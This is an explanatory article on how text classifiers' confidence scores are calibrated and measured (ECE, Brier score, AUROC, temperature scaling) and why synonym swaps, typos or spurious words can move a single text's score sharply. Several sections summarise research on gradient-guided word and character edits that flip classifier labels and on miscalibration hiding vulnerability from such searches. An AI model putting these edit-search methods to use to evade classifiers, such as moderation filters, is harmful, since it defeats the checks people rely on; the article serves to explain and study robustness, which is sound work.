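# Calibrated confidence scores in text classifiers and why small input edits can move them sharply

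## What a text classifier's confidence score is and how calibration is measured

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels and gives each label a probability. Companies use classifiers to sort film reviews into positive and negative, news articles by topic, and customer messages by department. The classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chose. People and software use this number to decide which outputs to accept and which to check, so it should match how often the classifier is right. This agreement is called calibration. For example, about 80% of the answers that a calibrated classifier gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Calibration is a property of the scores across many texts, so even a calibrated classifier's score for a single text can change sharply when someone swaps a word for a synonym or makes a typo.

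### From a film review to a score

A classifier with the labels positive, neutral and negative might receive the review "A slow start, but the last hour is wonderful". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The classifier's neural network turns each number into a vector (a list of numbers). Its layers then adjust each vector using the others, so the vector for "slow" comes to depend on the "but" that follows. The last layer converts the result into one raw number per label, called a logit. Logits can be negative or well above one, so they are not themselves probabilities. For this review, the logits might be 2.0 for positive, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for negative.

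A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With K labels and logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. For the review, the three exponentials are 7.389, 1.649 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 9.406, gives probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, so the classifier returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.786. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits. The gap between the two highest, here 1.5, is the logit margin.

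### Three kinds of classifier

The fine-tuned encoder is the oldest of the three kinds now in use. An encoder is a network that reads a text in both directions at once and has learned general patterns of language from large amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning trains it further on correctly labelled examples. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two encoders to distinguish joy, sadness, anger and fear in social-media texts in five languages. Every label has its own place in the output layer, so adding a label means training again.

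A general-purpose language model can do the same job without that training. It computes a logit for every token that could come next. In the arrangement that *GLiDE* (2026) describes, the developer puts the review, the question and the possible answers into one prompt, gives each answer a one-token code such as A or B, and ends the prompt just where the code would follow. A program then applies softmax to the logits of the answer codes alone. This restriction is needed because the model also assigns some probability to every other token. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) describes a variant for labels that are several tokens long. The variant averages the log-probabilities of each label's tokens, so that long labels are not at a disadvantage, and applies softmax to the averages.

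The newest kind is the typed decision model, which answers a question with probabilities over listed options and writes no text. The company TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, according to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers about it. Each request includes the options, so a developer can change them from one call to the next. In an example from *GLiDE*, a customer reports a damaged parcel and attaches two photos, and the model is asked what the agent should do. It gives probabilities of 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking for more information. Laya, a typed decision model with published weights, places a marker token before each option. A small network turns the vector at each marker into a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

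The second and third kinds are not sharply distinct. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes open decision models of both kinds, some with a dedicated output layer and others that use the logits of answer tokens. TypeSafe has not published how Jev works, and Piccolo and colleagues point out that a closed product of this kind could be a language model whose label probabilities the vendor reads out internally. OpenAI's decision service, one of the systems they tested, runs on the company's general model GPT-6 Luna. Tang and Zheng found no evidence in the early papers that the typed format by itself makes answers more accurate than ordinary label probabilities from a comparable model. All three kinds can be treated alike when measuring calibration, because each produces probabilities that sum to one.

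In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of Laya and Jev, Brom (2026) found three different quantities called "confidence". One is the highest probability. Another, which Jev returns, rescales this so that pure guessing among k options scores zero: (k × highest probability − 1) / (k − 1). Laya's "confidence" field holds a third, based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over all the options. For the film review these come to 0.786, 0.678 and 0.434, although the prediction is the same. A developer who sets a threshold of 0.7 would accept the review under the first definition and reject it under the other two. Jev's number converts exactly into the highest probability, so a threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. Laya's does not when there are three or more options, because the entropy measure can rank two texts in the opposite order. Calibration in the usual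 sense refers to the highest probability.

A classifier's confidence score is different from the confidence a language model states in words. A chat model may write "I am 80% sure", but it generates that 80 token by token, like the rest of the reply. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the two signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that disagree about which is better. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated in 2023, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities were better for less common questions. The 2026 paper adds that the result can change with how one measures, even when the answers stay the same. The scores discussed from here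 on are probabilities computed from logits unless a study used stated confidence.

### What calibration means

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work on neural classifiers uses. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(chosen label is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

The vertical bar reads "given that". The probability is taken over texts drawn from some population, so a classifier calibrated on film reviews may not be calibrated on restaurant reviews. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) compares calibration to weather forecasting. If it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, the forecaster is calibrated, whatever happened on any one of those days.

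The same holds for the review above. Its label is either right or wrong, and no observation of that one text could show that 0.786 was the correct score for it. The score gets its meaning from the other texts that score about 0.786. Brom states that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and does not describe any single answer.

The definition also covers only the chosen label. Two classifiers could both give "positive" 0.70 while one puts the remaining 0.30 on neutral and the other puts it on negative, which would matter to a business that treats angry customers differently. A stricter definition, full calibration, requires that among texts given the same list of probabilities, every label occurs as often as its listed probability. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that under full calibration the best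 policy is to trust the predictions and act as if they were correct, however much each kind of error matters, and that this guarantee fails for weaker forms. Full calibration is practical to guarantee only when there are very few labels. Most measurements on text check only the chosen label's calibration, which is enough for a rule that accepts or rejects that label.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

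Confidence is a continuous number, and hardly any two texts share exactly the same score, so nobody can check calibration directly at each score. The usual solution is to sort predictions into bins, such as those between 0.9 and 1.0, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against average confidence. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, because the classifier is right less often than its scores imply. The basic diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few texts.

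Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over the bins. Suppose a classifier labels 100 film reviews, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.70.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
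|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The classifier is overconfident by five percentage points in both groups.

The choice of bins can change the ECE a lot. If 31 of the lower group's 40 predictions were correct instead of 26, and the other 60 predictions stayed the same, the lower group would be underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.775 against a confidence of 0.70, and the ECE would be 0.06. But if all 100 predictions were put into a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.85, and the ECE would be zero because the two groups' errors cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists two weaknesses of binning, which are that it can hide errors in this way and that it is subject to sampling error.

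Sampling error usually has the opposite effect, making the measured ECE too high. A perfectly calibrated classifier that puts ten texts in a bin at 0.8 will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. Otherwise the bin shows a gap between confidence and accuracy, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in different bins can't cancel. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated data from a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences distributed like those of a real image classifier. Over a million simulations, ECE computed with 15 bins of equal width came out systematically well above the true value of zero. Bins that each held the same number of predictions gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the size of the sample. When they compared correction methods on ten image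 classifiers, the best method by standard ECE was also the best by a more careful reference estimate for only three of the classifiers.

In later work, ECE still depends on how predictions are binned. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed ECE on identical predictions with equal-width and equal-count bins and found differences of up to 0.037. That test used stated confidence, which clusters on a few round numbers and so makes ECE more sensitive to binning than usual, but a difference of that size would exceed many of the improvements that papers report. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, propose an estimator without bins. It trains a second model to correct the classifier's probabilities and measures on held-out data how much the correction helps. A larger improvement indicates a larger calibration error. Equal-width bins remain common, and Piccolo and colleagues and Brom both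 report ECE with 15 of them. An ECE is best read with its sample size and binning, and values from different papers are hard to compare without both.

### Scores that need no bins

Two older measures score each prediction directly, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, where the true label counts as 1 and every other label as 0. If the film review is positive, it contributes (0.786 − 1)² + 0.175² + 0.039², or about 0.08. If it is negative, it contributes 1.57, close to the maximum of 2. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. For the same review, −log p is 0.24 if the label is positive and 3.24 if it is negative. Negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

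Both are strictly proper, meaning that a classifier gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. Berta and colleagues recall that a proper score also splits into the calibration error and a remainder that measures how uncertain the outcome still is once the prediction is known. A Brier score can therefore improve because the probabilities became better calibrated or because the classifier became better at telling texts apart, and the total alone does not show which.

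AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups of texts. It is the probability that a randomly drawn case that should be caught gets a higher warning score than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. When AUROC is used to judge confidence, the wrong answers are the cases to catch, and lower confidence means a higher warning score. In the example with 100 reviews, 20 answers are wrong, 14 of them at 0.70 and 6 at 0.95. A random wrong answer has lower confidence than a random right one 47% of the time and the same confidence 43% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.47 + 0.43/2, or about 0.69. AUROC can also measure how well a score detects other kinds of cases, such as texts that somebody has altered.

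Calibration and ranking are separate properties, and a classifier can have either without the other. Pavlovic illustrates this with a model that ignores its input. To adapt the example to reviews, suppose 70% of all reviews are positive and a program always answers "positive, 0.70". It is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But every review gets the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the scores are useless for deciding which reviews to check. A classifier that gives 0.99 to each of its correct answers and 0.98 to each of its mistakes ranks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, yet if a fifth of its answers are wrong, its ECE with 15 equal-width bins is about 0.19. The constant program's weakness does show in its Brier score, which with two labels is 0.42, against zero for a classifier that is always right and always certain. This is a good reason to ask for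 a proper score alongside any ECE.

### How temperature scaling is fitted

Miscalibration of the kind in the table has a cheap remedy. Networks learn by lowering the negative log-likelihood on their training texts, and Guo and colleagues observed in 2017 that once a network labels almost all of those texts correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more certain. The result tends to be logits that lie too far apart. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T, the temperature, before softmax:

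pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

When T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. At T = 2, the film review's 0.786 falls to 0.59, with 0.28 for neutral and 0.13 for negative. As T grows, every label's probability approaches 1/K, and as T approaches zero, the highest probability approaches 1. Temperature scaling keeps the labels in the same order, so it never changes the predicted label and cannot stop an edit from flipping it.

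To fit T, a developer needs a validation set of labelled texts that the network did not train on, drawn from the same population as the texts it will classify in use. The developer runs the trained network over this set once without changing it, stores the logits, and searches for the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. The search takes a fraction of a second because T is the only free parameter and the curve has a single minimum. Some toolkits for training models, such as Ludwig, have this step built in. In Ludwig, a developer turns on temperature scaling with one line in the configuration file. For a news-topic classifier, the toolkit then fits the temperature on the validation split at the end of training, saves it with the model and applies it to every later prediction.

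If the 100 reviews have only two possible labels, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a logit margin of 2.94, and 0.70 to a margin of 0.85. The best temperature is about 1.34, which lowers 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.65. These are almost exactly the observed accuracies, so the ECE drops from 0.05 to nearly zero. The method works well here because both groups happen to need nearly the same correction. If one were overconfident and the other underconfident, no single temperature could correct both. With two labels, dividing the logits by T also keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stays at 0.69.

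### What people do with the score

The score is most often used with a threshold, above which the software acts alone and below which a person reviews the case. A rule that sends predictions below a threshold for review is called a confidence flag. The documentation of cappr, a library for classifying texts with language models, gives the example of content moderation, where a system can skip manual review of a post if the model is confident enough. Other systems pass doubtful cases to a larger and more expensive model. Tang and Zheng argue that a fair test depends on where the doubtful cases go. If they go to people, the developers should report calibration on held-out data and say how many cases they can have reviewed. If they go to a stronger model, the classifier should be compared with a cheap language model that also hands over its own doubtful cases. A classifier can also include "none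 of these" among its possible answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typed decision model for routing court documents in which a question can include this option, with a separately calibrated probability.

How a team picks the threshold determines whether such a rule needs calibrated scores or only a correct ranking. A team that can read 40 of every 100 reviews will read the 40 with the lowest confidence, so only the order of the scores matters. The scores themselves must be accurate if the team sets the threshold from costs. Suppose a mistake costs ten euros and a human check costs one. Accepting the classifier's label without a check is then cheaper when the chance of a mistake is below one in ten, so the threshold is 0.90. With the uncorrected scores in the table, the rule accepts the labels of the 60 reviews at 0.95 and sends the other 40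 reviews to a person. The team expects three mistakes among the 60 but gets six, which cost 60 euros, the same as checking all 60 by hand.

The flag catches 14 of the 20 mistakes, but whether it flags a given text depends only on that text's score. If a typo lowers a review's score from 0.92 to 0.88, the review moves from the automatic path to the reviewer's queue. If a different typo raises the score of a wrong answer from 0.88 to 0.92, nobody checks it.

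## Why a calibrated score can still jump when one word changes

Calibration is a property of groups of texts, so it doesn't directly limit how much an edit can change one text's score. The size of the change depends on what the network has learned about individual words and on how close the text already was to getting another label.

### Two calibrated classifiers, one of them unstable

Suppose a test set consists of 500 pairs of film reviews. The two reviews in a pair differ only in one synonym, so they have the same correct label. A classifier with the labels positive and negative predicts "positive" for all 1,000 reviews, with these scores:

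| Number of pairs | Scores of the two reviews | Pairs that are truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 150 |
| 150 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 150 |
| 150 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 75 |

The classifier gives 500 reviews a score of 0.9, 200 from the top row and 300 from the middle row. Of these, 150 + 300 = 450 (90%) are positive. It gives another 500 reviews a score of 0.6, and 150 + 150 = 300 (60%) of them are positive. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is zero. Yet swapping one synonym moves the score by 0.30 in 200 of the 500 pairs.

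In those 200 pairs, 75% of the reviews are positive, so 0.9 is too high and 0.6 is too low. The other reviews with the same scores cancel both errors. A better classifier could give 0.75 to both reviews in each of these pairs, 1.0 to the 150 pairs that are all positive, and 0.5 to the rest. It would be just as well calibrated, and no synonym swap in the test set would change its score. Both classifiers have the same ECE, but the Brier score is 0.33 for the unstable one and 0.30 for the stable one.

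The difference of 0.03 is an example of grouping loss, which Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux try to measure in *Beyond calibration* (2022). They subtract the calibration error from the expected Brier score and split the remainder into two parts. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among texts with the same score. Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain even if the classifier gave every text its true probability. In their example, 60% of the people who get a risk score of 0.6 on a cancer test have cancer, but the group could consist of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

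Nobody can observe the true probability for a single text, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide texts with the same score into regions and compare how often each label occurs in each. For example, the paired reviews that score 0.9 could be split according to their partner's score: 75% are positive when the partner scores 0.6, and 100% when the partner scores 0.9. With this estimator, they found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on data from a different population than the training data.

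A score with grouping loss can mean two different things. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a program that predicts heads with a probability of 50%. The coin may be fair, or the program may be unable to distinguish two coins with opposite biases. The classifier of paired reviews also fails to distinguish cases that differ, and it gives different scores to reviews that it should treat alike.

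This costs most near a decision threshold, according to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025). At the earlier prices of ten euros per mistake and one euro per human check, accepting all 500 reviews scored 0.9 costs 500 euros, because 50 of them are misclassified. All 50 are among the 200 reviews whose partner scored 0.6. A team that knew this could check only those 200, for 200 euros, and accept the other 300 without a mistake.

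Stricter forms of calibration would reveal the problem in this test set. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) describes one that requires calibration within every subgroup above a chosen size. The 200 reviews that score 0.9 and have a partner scoring 0.6 make up a fifth of the test set, and only 75% of them are positive, so the classifier would fail this requirement if the minimum size were a fifth of the test set or less. But a single edited text is too small a group for such a test.

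### Edited texts are missing from the test set

Ordinary calibration limits how many of the review pairs can have the scores 0.9 and 0.6. If all 500 did, the reviews at 0.9 would have the same labels as the reviews at 0.6, so the share of positives could not be 90% in one group and 60% in the other. But up to 400 pairs could jump by 0.30 without any calibration error, if 360 of those 400 were positive and the other 100 pairs were all negative and scored 0.6 both times.

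Even this limit applies only because both versions of each review are in the test set. A normal test set contains each review only as its author wrote it, so versions with a different synonym or a typo don't affect the ECE. Adding edited texts until they make up 0.1% of the set can raise the ECE by at most 0.001, even if the classifier gets every one wrong with full confidence.

The same confidence score can mean something different on edited texts. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on French texts with lists of candidate answers. When Qwen3-14B gave a confidence between 40% and 50%, its confidence averaged about 46% on both the original and the heavily edited texts. Within that range, it was right 50.91% of the time on the originals and 33.58% of the time on the edited texts.

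*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) reports a larger gap for a model that guesses a writer's native language. On the original texts, its accuracy was 88.9% and its average confidence 92.4%. After a language model paraphrased the texts, accuracy fell to 28.7% but confidence only to 56.4%. A paraphrase may remove the habits that reveal a writer's native language, so some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, but confidence would have had to fall about 28 points further to match it.

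Averages can also hide changes when the test includes the edited texts. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making small edits, reports multiple-choice results for a type of edit called "confusable words". The edit changed about fifty answers on each model, but every model's average accuracy stayed almost the same because some right answers became wrong and some wrong answers became right.

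### Estimating the effect of a single word

The vector that a token has before the network's first layer adjusts it is its embedding. Swapping one token for another replaces one embedding, and calculus gives a first estimate of what this does to the logit margin m:

change in m ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new words. The gradient g has one number for each embedding coordinate, and each number is the rate at which the margin changes as that coordinate changes. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

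Suppose embeddings had three coordinates, the gradient at the word "wonderful" were (2, −1, 0.5), and the review had a score of 0.90, or a margin of 2.20. One synonym changes the embedding by (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2). The estimated change in the margin is −0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −1.5, so the score drops to 0.67. Another synonym, equally far from "wonderful", changes the embedding by (0.2, 0.6, 0.4). The estimated change is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, so the score stays at 0.90. The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Real embeddings have many more coordinates. BERT-base, an encoder Google released in 2018, has 768, and a contribution of 0.002 from each would move the margin by about 1.5.

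In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) tested a classifier that read news articles letter by letter. They ran the network once forwards and once backwards, and used the resulting gradient to estimate how much each possible one-letter change would raise the classifier's error. One article reported that the township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labelled it World with a probability of 57%. When "mood" became "mooP", it labelled the article Sci/Tech with a probability of 95%.

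Whole words allow many more possible changes. The film reviews used in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) averaged 32 words. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, a review of that length has 960,000 possible one-word replacements, and trying them all took 415 seconds per review. Xu and colleagues therefore used the same kind of formula to estimate the log-probability of the correct label, and ran the classifier only on the most promising replacements.

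A gradient-based estimate of an edit's effect can be wrong, so the edit has to be tested on the model itself. The estimate treats the network as a straight line, which works only for small steps, and words come from a fixed list, so even the nearest synonym may be a large step away. *GlitchMiner* (2024) traces errors in such estimates to this distance. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) also calls the approximation imperfect and evaluates the 50 best candidates on the model. The gradient changes after every edit, so the estimated effects of two edits do not simply add up. The estimate also does not set an upper limit on the change, because establishing such a limit requires a mathematical proof.

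The formula also doesn't account for meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" may have a large estimated effect, but that edit should change the label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only close synonyms of the same part of speech, they could flip the labels of just 2% of the film reviews that a word-based classifier had labelled correctly. Later searches with looser rules flipped most of them.

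### A typo can change the tokens

A synonym often replaces one token with another, but a typo can also change the number of tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) gives an example in which the tokenizer of the multilingual encoder mBERT keeps "doctor" whole but splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". The network then gets the embeddings of two word pieces that it has mostly seen in other words, and every later token shifts by one position. The first-order formula does not cover this case directly, because no single new embedding replaces the old one. *TokSuite* found that tokenizers that keep whole words tend to be less robust to such errors, while those that always use smaller pieces split the misspelled word more consistently.

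In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared BERT-base with PIXEL, which reads text as an image and needs no tokenizer. They trained both models on 24,000 clean film-review sentences, then added simulated typing errors to the test sentences. At the highest error rate, 40%, BERT's inputs were 29.8% longer in tokens, and it lost 20.4% of its original accuracy, while PIXEL lost 3.5%. This does not prove that the tokenizer caused the difference, because the models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and training objective. PIXEL was also less accurate on clean text.

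The remaining evidence on token splits is mixed. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that language models generally do better when the tokenizer splits none of the words in an input. Inputs with split words probably also contain rarer words, so they may be harder for other reasons. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) trained small language models on text with randomly varied splits. Accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.41 on questions with keyboard errors but fell from 0.59 to 0.41 on questions with contractions.

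However, *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct coped well when the tokenizer split Chinese text into single characters without changing the text itself. An unusual split alone may therefore do little harm to a large model, but a typo also changes the spelling.

Classifiers that don't use word pieces can still have this problem, as the "mooP" example shows. That classifier built a vector for each word from its letters. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the five words with the most similar vectors included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for harmful changes, while Tang and colleagues used random typing errors, so their results do not contradict each other.

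### Words that merely correlate with a label

Classifiers also learn to rely on words whose meaning is unrelated to the label. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a simple film-review classifier that learns one weight per word. Words that express approval, such as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", get large positive weights. So do "animated" and "spielberg", which don't express approval but occurred more often in positive reviews.

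In this kind of classifier, the logit margin is a constant plus the weights of the words in the text, so the first-order estimate is exact. Suppose "animated" has a weight of 1.2 and "cartoon" a weight of −0.1. Replacing "animated" with "cartoon" then reduces the margin by 1.3, which lowers a review's score from 0.80 to 0.52.

Suppose 80% of the reviews that mention Spielberg are positive and 60% of the others are. A classifier that looks only for his name, and gives 0.8 if it finds it and 0.6 if not, is perfectly calibrated. If an editor replaces "Spielberg" with "the director", the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6, although the reviewer's opinion of the film is the same. Checking calibration on held-out reviews does not reveal this problem, because his name is correlated with positive reviews there too.

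Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, go further and argue that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" should not determine a review's label by itself, because it can be negated or used sarcastically. By this standard, almost any real dataset has spurious correlations. A trained classifier doesn't necessarily use all of them, so *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for correlations in the data and then tests which ones the classifier depends on.

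Some of these correlations arise by pure chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) calculates how many to expect in an idealised classifier that counts each word separately:

expected number = V × [1 − Φ(γ / σ)], where σ² = (1/D) × (1/p − 1)

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and there are 10,000 uninformative words, each with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any given example. Under a normal approximation, about 570 of these words would raise one label's score by at least 0.5 by chance. With ten times as much data, almost none of them would, but words ten times rarer would then be as likely to do so as these were in the smaller training set.

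Collecting more data therefore reduces the effects of chance, at least for common words, but not the biases in how people write and select the texts. Gardner and colleagues show that, once such bias is taken into account, realistic datasets deviate further from the researchers' standard as they grow.

Neural networks have no fixed weight per word, but something similar happens in their embeddings. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) found that training moves spurious words close to words that do express the label. If a director's name ends up near words of praise, replacing it can affect the score much as deleting a compliment would. Xu and colleagues saw a case of this with a BERT classifier for news topics, which repeatedly relabeled business articles as technology when the word "online" was inserted.

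### Why low scores usually flip first

The same change in the logit margin has a different effect on different scores. With two labels, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

and its slope, the rate at which it changes with m, is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.24 at a score of 0.60 and only 0.029 at 0.97. An edit that lowers the margin by 0.1 therefore lowers a score of 0.60 by about 0.024 and a score of 0.97 by about 0.003.

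A text scored 0.97 also has a logit margin of 3.48 to lose before its label changes, while a text scored 0.60 has only 0.41. If an edit lowers each margin by 1, the score of 0.97 falls to 0.92. The score of 0.60 falls to 0.36, so the classifier now predicts the other label with a confidence of 0.64. The label of the text at 0.60 is therefore much easier to change, provided that edits move both margins equally.

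This condition often fails. The change, to a first-order estimate, depends on the gradient at the edited word and the distance to its replacement, and both vary from text to text. Most of the margin for a review scored 0.97 may come from one heavily weighted word, while a review scored 0.60 may contain many words with a little weight each, so that no single replacement changes the score much.

Ranking texts by margin can still be useful even if the margins do not move equally. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) consider the smallest change to each input that would flip its label, and call an input fragile if that change is small. They show that a threshold on the logit margin can separate fragile from stable inputs perfectly, whatever size counts as small, if and only if the logit margin ranks the inputs in the same order as the size of that smallest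 change.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested the logit margin as a warning sign on 32 image classifiers trained to withstand small changes found by search. It worked well for 30 of them, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. For the other two, the AUROC was 0.67 and 0.83. These results may not carry over to text, where an edit cannot be arbitrarily small. The researchers also point out that in networks without such training, practically every image is close to flipping to another label, so there may be little difference between images to rank.

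On average, ordinary edits to text flip answers with small probability margins more often than answers with large ones. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* sorted each model's correct answers into four equal groups by margin, and in all six models the group with the smallest margins had the most flips.

A large margin does not guarantee a stable label, even when nobody edits the text. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) ran classifiers on unchanged texts under different technical conditions. In 3.65 million comparisons, rounding numbers differently or moving the computation from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor never changed a label when the logit margin was 4 or more. Padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, did change labels at such margins, in 51 of 46,006 decisions between two labels. With two labels, a margin of 4 means a score of 0.98. Padding evidently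 moved a few margins much further than most, and a high score gives little protection against such unusually large shifts.

### What temperature scaling does to a jump

Temperature scaling divides the logit margin, and any change in it, by the temperature. If an edit lowers the margin of a text scored 0.970 by 4.5, then without scaling the margin falls from 3.48 to −1.02 and the score from 0.970 to 0.264. At a temperature of 2, the same edit lowers the score from 0.850 to 0.375. The drop shrinks from 0.71 to 0.48, but the predicted label still flips, because dividing a negative margin by 2 leaves it negative.

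A higher temperature can make some jumps larger. If an edit lowers a margin from 8 to 5, the score falls from 0.9997 to 0.993 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, it falls from 0.982 to 0.924, a drop about nine times as large. The drop is smaller at the lower temperature because scores very close to 1 change little when the margin changes. A developer who corrects an overconfident classifier may therefore see its highest scores become less stable, even though the network reacts to edits exactly as before.

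Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, used extreme temperatures to set a film-review classifier's average confidence to 50% or to 99.98%, changing nothing else. Its accuracy was 88.96% in both cases, since no label changed.

The extremely confident version nevertheless seemed much harder to fool. Raina and colleagues used a program that replaces words and measures the change in the probabilities to find which replacements help. It cut the original classifier's accuracy to 20.42%, but the extremely confident version's only to 59.29%, because that version's probabilities hardly changed and gave the program little information about which replacements helped. When Raina and colleagues recalibrated the logits for the search and then tested the resulting edits on the extremely confident version, its accuracy fell to 20.45%.

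## Calibration measured on held-out text

Most evidence on calibration comes from held-out texts, labelled texts that the classifier did not see in training. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks, including some text classifiers, could be accurate but badly overconfident, and that temperature scaling removed much of the calibration error. Desai and Durrett's *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Both had larger calibration errors on text from a different source than their training data. Models have changed since then, but studies from 2026 still find the same pattern in encoders.

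### Three kinds of classifier on the same texts

Piccolo and colleagues measured calibration for fine-tuned encoders, typed decision models and general-purpose language models on the same ten social-media datasets, which contain 12,633 test texts. They fine-tuned two encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on one dataset at a time and tested each both on that dataset and on the others. The typed decision models and the language models had no training on these datasets. To recalibrate a system, Piccolo and colleagues split each test set in half, fitted a temperature on one half, measured the error on the other, and swapped the halves.

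| System | ECE as returned | ECE after recalibration | Brier score as returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 |
| OpenAI's decision service | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 |
| tabularisai, trained on the same dataset | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on the same dataset | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 |
| tabularisai, trained on another dataset | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 |
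| XLM-EMO, trained on another dataset | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, label probabilities | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, label probabilities | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 |

Before recalibration, the typed decision models were better calibrated than the encoders, even on datasets the encoders had trained on. After recalibration, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. The encoders were mainly overconfident, with a best temperature averaging 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI's service. Strands Decider 2B, an open typed decision model with two billion parameters, was slightly underconfident, with a temperature of 0.8. On datasets the encoders had trained on, their Brier scores did not differ significantly from those of the typed decision models, because the encoders' higher accuracy offset their worse calibration.

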